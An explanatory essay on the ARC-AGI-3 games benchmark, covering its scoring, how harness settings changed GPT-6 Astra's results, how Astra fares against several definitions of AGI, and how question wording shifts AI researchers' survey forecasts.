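ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games and tried to ensure that knowledge from elsewhere wouldn't help. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and don't use conventions such as green meaning "go". They rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, collide and fall. To check that two games differed enough, the studio looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions put together, the games were probably too similar. Random play shouldn't win any level after the first more than once in 10,000 tries.

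The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half of them for testing companies' models and half for a contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number did.

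ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people in ten solved each one. A typical visitor might well have failed some of them. The baseline also leaves out anyone who got stuck on a level, so on hard levels a model is compared with the better players. However, models can think for any length of time between moves, because ARC Prize counts only moves in the game, while the visitors had at most 30 minutes per game.

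### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the model's actions with the human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions and a model needs 30. Its score is (20 ÷ 30)², or 44%. With 40 actions it would get 25%, and with 100 it would get 4%. ARC Prize stops the run at 100 actions, five times the baseline. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything until something works. A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level, which can make up for slow play on another.

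Later levels count for more:

game score = sum of (level number × level score) ÷ sum of all the level numbers

In a game with six levels, the level numbers add up to 21. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 21, or 48%. It can't score more than that without completing the fifth level, however fast it was on the first four. The overall score is the average over all the games.

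The average human tester scored about 48% on the public games, according to an estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in showing that people do badly, but the estimate is plausible because many testers didn't finish. A model that scores 100% has therefore done much better than the average tester.

### Eight months of scores

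The scores ARC Prize first published in March were even lower than those people now quote. The original baseline was the second-best of the ten human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. After ARC Prize changed the baseline to the middle player in April, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and took the lead.

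| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (as rescored in April) |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
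| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Claude Opus 5 might have scored higher than 30.16% at its maximum effort setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test it only at "High", one setting below. The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists Astra at 99.95%, so they are probably comparable with that score and not with Astra's 62.7%.

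High scores on the older ARC tests don't guarantee a high score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-1 consists of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In November, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. But with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9% run was more expensive than human play, though, at $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

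### What the model remembers between moves

The two September scores come from the same model with the same weights. They differ because of the harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

ARC Prize started with a very plain harness and used it for every company's models, because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the models, not of the engineers who write software for them. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize took this as evidence that strategies people build into a harness don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

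In July OpenAI objected that its models were losing earlier context under the plain harness. The models generate private reasoning before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning right after the move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens, fewer than the around 50 actions people need for one level of a public game.

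GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text, after OpenAI changed two settings so that the model would not lose its earlier thinking. One setting kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. A player who pushes a block without effect might suspect that it moves only while a light is on. If she then forgets everything except her list of moves, she can see that the push failed, but she has to think of the light all over again.

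Chollet accepted part of the objection. According to The Decoder, he thinks a harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" should not be allowed, but general settings are fair if every customer can use them. He conceded that companies with different settings might not compete on equal terms, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize therefore tested Astra both ways. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write for itself. Astra's notes were very compressed. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a plan to move some coloured parts in order. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

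In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% on the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% on the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting, including "none". On that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping the conversation itself. In the Standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than on "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but with reasoning off, Astra may have done its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps.

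Astra could evidently work out the rules of nearly every game, but with the Standard harness it often lost track of what it had worked out. Memory alone isn't enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help and scored only 38.3% on easier games. In both cases the learning happened in the context and notes, without changing the weights.

### Should the harness count?

Many headlines compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still an enormous jump. (Even scores from the plain harness aren't strictly comparable across the year. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that the foundation had reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward.)

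The case for judging the model alone is that everyone gets the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. Deciding what to write down is a skill, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published before the launch, listed memory among the abilities the games would require.

But a person remembers her reasoning from one move to the next, and ARC Prize's testers didn't need a notepad to do so. The adapter lets the model keep its reasoning too, and it contains no knowledge of the games. TNW notes that any developer can use the same features. The 99.9% figure is the fairer measure of whether an AI system learns as efficiently as a person. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and buyers can use it to see that Astra may do much worse in software that discards its reasoning.

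This argument doesn't extend to every harness. ARC Prize also ran Astra in one called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a route, predicting the patrols and fighting. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers couldn't run code.

Results from outside companies need even more caution. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent for unfamiliar games, explains that outside researchers can normally test only on the 25 public games. ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

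### Why a full score isn't proof of AGI

Soon after the launch, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize says Astra has made that progress. OpenAI's president and others claim that Astra is AGI, but ARC Prize doesn't, because the games are small and predictable. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a fixed goal. Much human work has neither property. A new head teacher, for example, has to decide what a better school would look like, and a plan that worked last year may fail with different pupils.

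The games are also short. People who solved one typically took about eight minutes, while learning a trade takes years, so ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether a model would keep learning for that long. It also doesn't test whether playing nine games makes a model better at the tenth. ARC Prize's definition refers to any skill a human can acquire, and 55 puzzle games are a narrow sample of those skills.

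Critics could fairly complain that ARC Prize can always find another reason not to call a system AGI. The foundation calls the gap between AI and people a moving target and expects to write a new test each time AI closes part of it. This helps find weaknesses but leaves open which test would be the last. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

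### When developers train for the test

Chollet's definition takes prior experience into account, but the scoring formula counts only actions within the game. If a company had trained a model on a million similar games, the model might need very few actions in a new one, just as Ben's years on a similar keyboard gave him a head start on the unfamiliar one. The model would score high, but under Chollet's definition it would deserve less credit than a model that got the same score without that training.

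ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. A model can repeatedly invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, correctly took 3 to be green and 6 to be magenta. The prompt had not named the test or said which number stood for which colour, so the model had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training.

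Keeping the ARC-AGI-3 games private prevents models from memorising them, but developers can still train on games of the same kind. They have known the format since July 2025, when ARC Prize released three games as a preview. Developers don't publish enough about their training to show whether training on similar games explains the scores.

The other evidence is mixed. TNW reports that on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored the same at launch as the model it replaced, which would be surprising if its ability to learn had improved generally. But models also do well in games unrelated to ARC. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, though, and the training data may have covered the original well.

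A test in an entirely new format would help separate quick learning from long preparation. Only the first models to take it would give a reliable result, because developers could train later models for it.

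## GPT-6 Astra: one model judged by several definitions of AGI

ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI after testing it, but two of the industry's best-known executives called it that within days of its release. The term has no agreed meaning, so nobody has the authority to overrule them. Astra falls well short of some definitions and meets at least one, which the chatbots of 2023 also meet. For other definitions, nobody has the evidence to decide.

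### What Brockman and Huang said

On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left readers to decide whether Astra met their own definition, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports. The technology writer Siegler quotes him as calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. Days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*.

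Earlier in the year, Brockman had come closer to giving a criterion. R&D World reported that he thought OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, and that within a couple of years AI would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra can't do that yet. AGI Society lists its score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, as 72.6%.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were on their way. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the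 town "the birthplace of AGI". Both men stand to gain if people believe the claim, though that doesn't make it false. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay urging extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

It was Huang's second such announcement of 2026. He had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI existed, but he meant an AI agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

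AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold in September. The Next Web says that Brockman was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he was, that description doesn't specify how to measure smartness or which humans to compare the systems with. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

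### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI comes from its charter, which Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* quotes: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system would not qualify if it needed constant supervision, did worse than people, or excelled only at programming.

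The definition doesn't specify how to count "most". If physical work such as nursing and bricklaying counts, a model without a body would have to do nearly everything else to qualify. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, recalls the definition as covering "all" economically valuable work rather than "most", which would be a far harder test.

The Remote Labor Index is a partial test of the charter's definition. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI agent has to complete the whole project to the standard a client would expect from a professional. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. By July 2026, Anthropic's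 Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Those results predate Astra, and progress has been quick, but an agent would need to more than triple Fable 5's rate to complete half the projects.

The direct evidence about Astra covers one profession, tax accounting. At the launch, OpenAI said the model could draft a tax return from a W-2, the form American employers use to report wages. In *DAYJOB*, Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, gave models 50 harder assignments involving partnerships, estates and international tax, with 1,789 files to read. An attempt passed if it met at least 95% of the marking criteria. Astra passed on 4.8% of its attempts, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed on 10.8%.

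The threshold is strict, and some human accountants would probably miss it too. A draft that meets 85% of the criteria could still save an accountant hours, which would make Astra a useful assistant. But on this evidence, Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition, which requires a system that outperforms people with little supervision.

### A grid of breadth and performance

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and then replaces the yes-or-no question with a grid. One side separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other ranks performance in five levels above "no AI":

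- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: better than 90% of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: better than 99%.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

"Skilled" means that a system is compared only with people who can do the task at all. For Portuguese translation, that means people who know Portuguese. The 2023 version of ChatGPT was general but only "emerging". The "competent" general level best matches what people usually mean by AGI, and it requires a system to reach the median on most cognitive tasks. These include learning new skills but not physical tasks.

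Astra is clearly at least an emerging AGI on this grid. Showing that it is a competent one would require testing it on a wide range of tasks and comparing it on each with a sample of people who have the skill. The existing evidence is patchy. Astra usually needed fewer moves than the typical successful player in ARC Prize's games, but it does not yet match tax accountants at their work. Because the definition requires competence at "most tasks", a few very good or very bad results wouldn't settle whether Astra meets it.

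### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which sounds much like the popular standard. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. The theory divides human thinking into broad abilities, based on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper's test covers ten of these abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and AGI requires a score of 100%.

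| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

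Most of the gain between the two models came from reasoning, mathematics, sight and hearing. Retrieval, which includes not making things up, didn't improve. Both models scored zero for storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. One test of storage is whether a system consistently applies a user's correction later without a reminder.

Astra has no published score. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) still gave GPT-5's 57% as the highest, and in August, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the battery still listed scores for only the two older models. Astra can't improve on GPT-5's mathematics score, because GPT-5 already had full marks. Its success in unfamiliar games suggests a gain in reasoning, but that could raise the total by at most three points. Even with full marks for everything except storage, Astra would score 90% and not be AGI by this definition.

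*Continual Learning*, the essay on what AI systems still lack, cites an objection by Fourati (2025) to taking a plain average of the scores, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. It says his alternative better accounts for how the abilities depend on each other. The choice of method can greatly change the total. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's single zero would make its total zero.

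The 100% threshold is also an odd standard for human-level intelligence. A deaf historian would lose marks for auditory processing, but nobody would say she lacked general intelligence. The battery is more useful as a profile of strengths and gaps than as a pass-or-fail test. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that it measures mental abilities and doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate, so a model could do well on it and badly by the definition in OpenAI's charter, or the reverse.

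### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus co-signed that definition, but after Huang's post he pointed to a different test. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had made a bet about ten very different tasks. They agreed that a system able to do eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

Some of the tasks are things many people can do, such as learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Others are writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check, producing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of these look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair, since no human being has done eight of the ten. Passing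 the test would be strong evidence of generality, but a system could fail it and still be as general as a person.

The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces Marcus's comment, written when Astra came out, that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew. He is a party to the bet, and he was writing before outsiders had used Astra much. Two of the tasks already look closer than his remark implies, though completing both would still leave eight. ARC Prize's games test quick learning, but they are far smaller than commercial video games. Astra also wrote a Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, but the task is to convert the written argument, and Astra's proof differed from it.

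Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested a single task that may be harder than all of these: coming up with general relativity after being trained only on what people knew in 1910. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, uses this as an example of a definition based on invention. Mike Knoop of ARC Prize thinks invention is the main ability still missing, and ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI".

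### AGI since 2023

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford used a much less demanding standard for AGI. They argued that AGI had arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view, and he told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

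Musser objects that this isn't true of people. Someone with brain damage can lose language and still play chess, do mathematics and compose music, so language and general intelligence must be at least partly separate. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models are built differently, with no clean division between language and reasoning.

Two of the field's founders think AGI requires more than a wide range of abilities. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be compact and learn well from far less reading than a person does, whereas today's models are trained on most of the internet. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

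Astra easily meets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard for AGI. GPT-4 also met it, despite scoring only 27% on the ten-ability battery, so September 2026 was not a milestone under this definition.

### Evidence from other models

AGI Society assessed Astra against a longer list of tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It published the assessment on 10 September, a week after the launch, when few of the tests could have been run on the new model. Its table lists "Prior GPT evidence" for the first two tests, Alan Turing's Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test. In the Imitation Game, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't account for.

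Results from older models make it reasonable to expect Astra to do well, since new models usually keep the abilities of old ones. But those results don't show that Astra does well, because training can also weaken an ability. For example, training a chatbot to be open about being a machine may make it worse at Turing's game.

The Navier–Stokes proof raises the same difficulty in the other direction. OpenAI announced it within days of Brockman's and Huang's remarks, and it would count heavily under any definition that values discovery. But a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped check it. As AGI Society points out, abilities shown across several systems don't necessarily all belong to one of them. Brockman's claim was partly about OpenAI, which might reasonably count all its models, while Huang's was about Astra.

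The AGI Society's list also includes tests that need a body, such as the Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. *Levels of AGI* and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Australian Computer Society that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

### Which definitions require learning in use

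Most of these definitions don't require any lasting change from use, although AGI is popularly expected to keep learning. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does, because it awards marks for memory storage. The consultancy Forrester also included "self-learning" in its August 2025 definition, along with collaboration and tool-building. It concluded that Astra narrowly passes because the model wrote its own software for unfamiliar games and improved its play as it went, but Forrester concedes that this learning is lost when the run ends.

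That verdict depends on a lenient first stage. Forrester defines AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains, but software can reach the first stage, "competent AGI", by working in only one domain under close supervision.

| Definition | Requirement | Verdict on Astra | Must it learn lastingly in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most paid work, largely unsupervised | Not met on present evidence | No |
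| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Undecided | Must be able to learn skills, but needn't do so from its users |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks for ten human abilities | No score published | Yes |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten difficult tasks | Not met, as far as anyone has shown | No |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Open-ended range | Met, as it was in 2023 | No |
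| Forrester | Learn, collaborate and build tools | Barely met, by its own reckoning | No, one session is enough |

The charter's "no" may be misleading. The charter doesn't mention learning, but many jobs involve months of learning how a particular office works, so a system that forgot everything each evening might be unable to do them.

The difficult question for Hendrycks and colleagues' battery is where a model has to store what it learns. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that AGI might mean a model that learns continuously, and asked whether writing things down was only a step towards that. Brockman said that what mattered was whether the system learned from its users and adapted to them, and that whether memory goes into the weights or into a "scratchpad" of notes was a detail. He added that notes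 had already gone much further than people expected two years earlier, when the usual answer was a longer context.

Suppose a user tells her assistant once to write dates with the day before the month, and it still does so months later. For her, the result is the same whether the assistant saved a note or its weights changed. If the examiners accept notes, Astra with a good harness might earn some of the ten points for storage. *Continual Learning* takes the stricter view that such workarounds create only an illusion of memory.

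Brockman also said that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions to teach its models how the company does things, and that some of these instructions now make Astra perform worse because it can find better ways by itself. A system that relies on such notes therefore also needs a way to discard those that no longer help.

### AGI in the agreement with Microsoft

Until April 2026, a claim like Brockman's could have had legal consequences. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which an independent panel would have decided, according to iClarified (2026). *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes the contract's AGI clause as ending Microsoft's exclusive deal if OpenAI reached AGI, whereas heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* describes it as giving Microsoft a right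 to terminate the agreement.

Willison (2026) compares two statements by OpenAI and Microsoft. On 27 February, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it would stay the same. On 27 April, they announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The share remains 20%, but the total is now capped. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but other cloud companies can now sell them too. The Decoder reports that the AGI clause has been removed.

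So by September neither the payments nor the licence depended on AGI. Brockman reminded reporters of this when they asked whether he was making a formal declaration. If he had made the same remark in March, Microsoft's lawyers would have asked him to clarify it.

### When the details come into view

In an interview with TRT World that seems to date from 2024, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that, for practical purposes, AGI was whatever level of intelligence led OpenAI to cut its obligations to Microsoft. The new contract has made that remark out of date, but another point he made still applies. He said the differences between definitions didn't matter much while AGI was far away, but matter more as it gets closer, just as "details of the terrain come into view" for someone approaching the ground.

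Suppose one system met a definition of AGI in 2023 and another will meet a stricter one in 2033. In 1983, those events were 40 and 50 years away, and hardly anyone would have planned differently for one than for the other. In 2026, the first happened three years ago and the second is still seven years away.

People can make some decisions without settling whether Astra is AGI. Bauschard, who writes about education, thinks Astra could make many of the assumptions behind schooling obsolete either way. A head teacher, for example, can change the homework based on what pupils can do with Astra.

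A law on AGI has to define what it applies to. The computer scientist Pei Wang told TRT World that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". If a parliament required a licence for AGI, the law would cover every major chatbot since 2023 under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, but might not yet cover any under the definition in OpenAI's charter.

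## Surveys and forecasting panels: how the question moves the date

Forecasters have to say what they mean by AGI, and a small change in wording can move their dates by decades. The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked about the same prospect in two ways. The researchers' combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 for machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply.

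### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

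Respondents to both questions were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They were also told to judge feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that could replace every pharmacist would count even if no pharmacy used one.

On these definitions, the occupations can't take longer than the tasks. A pharmacist checks prescriptions, looks for drugs that interact badly, advises customers and orders stock. Deciding what to do first and noticing when something is wrong are tasks too. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do all of hers, and the same goes for every other job. Anyone who gives the tasks an even chance by 2047 should therefore give the occupations at least an even chance by then.

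The gap has appeared in all four surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which had only 352 respondents. Later surveys were much larger. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts often assigns different versions of a question to respondents at random, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap between the two sets of answers.

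Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's pairs and then averages the curves, so these dates aren't the middle respondent's answer. If half the group gave a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50%, although nobody held that view.

The two forecasts are much closer at the 10% level. In 2023 the combined forecast reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations, a gap of ten years. The 69-year gap at 50% therefore probably comes from people who give a lot of weight to very distant dates when they think about occupations.

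### Why occupations might seem harder

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". They point out two differences between the questions besides their definitions.

Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a world war might therefore give a later date for occupations. But the risk of disruption would have to be high to explain so long a delay. Suppose respondents put the chance of full automation by 2116 at 80% if science continues normally. To lower that to 50%, they would have to see a 37.5% chance of a disaster that delays it past 2116. Some may be that pessimistic, but it would be surprising if most were.

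The other difference is what people had to think about first. Before the question about all occupations, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most popular answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and healthcare. Someone who has just named such an occupation will probably base their date for "all occupations" on it. AI Impacts didn't ask the other group to think of the hardest task to automate. This seems the more promising explanation, and AI Impacts could test it by asking one group about all occupations without the earlier questions.

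Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more possibilities in their preprint. People may imagine a job as including manual work but a "task" as something done at a desk. Or they may read "automation" as meaning that employers have replaced their staff, although the question told them not to. Manual work can't explain much of the gap by itself, because respondents to the same survey gave AI an even chance of wiring a new house within 17 years, by 2040. Adoption could explain more, since laws, unions or nervous patients might lead a hospital to keep its surgeons for decades after a machine could do better.

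AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they joined it, which gives a rough check on which date fits their other beliefs. If a researcher joined five years ago and thinks the area has covered a fifth of the distance since then, the remaining four-fifths would take 20 years at the same speed. The median answer implied 19 years, close to the 24 years that people gave for every task and far from the 93 they gave for every occupation. The check isn't decisive, because it assumes a steady pace and the last area to reach human level would take longer than the typical one.

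### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also found that the form of the question changed forecasts substantially, even when the definition of AGI stayed the same. It asked half the respondents to name the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half to give the chance that it would happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the milestone of AI being able to do every task, the forecasts reached 50% in 2040 (after 17 years) when respondents named years and in 2057 (after 34 years) when they named probabilities.

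The published date of 2047 combines these groups with equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable because Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, but the date depends partly on that choice.

These effects are large compared with the effect of new evidence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date 69 years later, about five times as far.

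In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski finds that people have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the later date for occupations. He argues for combining both into a single estimate, because publishing two lets people choose the one they like.

The wording of a question can also change when other people report the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect. But it describes the first question as asking about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower standard than the survey's actual one, which was doing every task better and more cheaply. If AI Impacts had asked the question as the review describes it, the gap would be easy to explain, because machines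 could match typical people in most professions long before they outperformed them in all.

### The survey of 2024

AI Impacts collected its latest survey answers in December 2024 and published them more than 18 months later in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article by the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, the forecast date for every task moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098. AI Impacts still doesn't know why the two dates are so far apart.

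AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. Its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws from. If those researchers expect faster progress, including more of them would give earlier dates. On the other hand, people who are optimistic about what AI can do may be more likely to become AI researchers, which would make the survey's dates too early.

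The bigger limitation is that the respondents had not seen any of the models of 2025 or 2026, so 2042 reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024. Their knowledge of the field also didn't make them accurate about individual milestones. In 2023 they thought AI would take 27 years to solve a problem such as the Clay Institute's, but the Navier–Stokes proof came after three.

### Metaculus: two lists of tests

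Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, defines AGI through specific tests instead of words such as "every task". It has one question about a "weakly general" system and another about a "general" one. Each question sets four tests that a single system must pass, so a chess program combined with a chatbot wouldn't count.

| Ability | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
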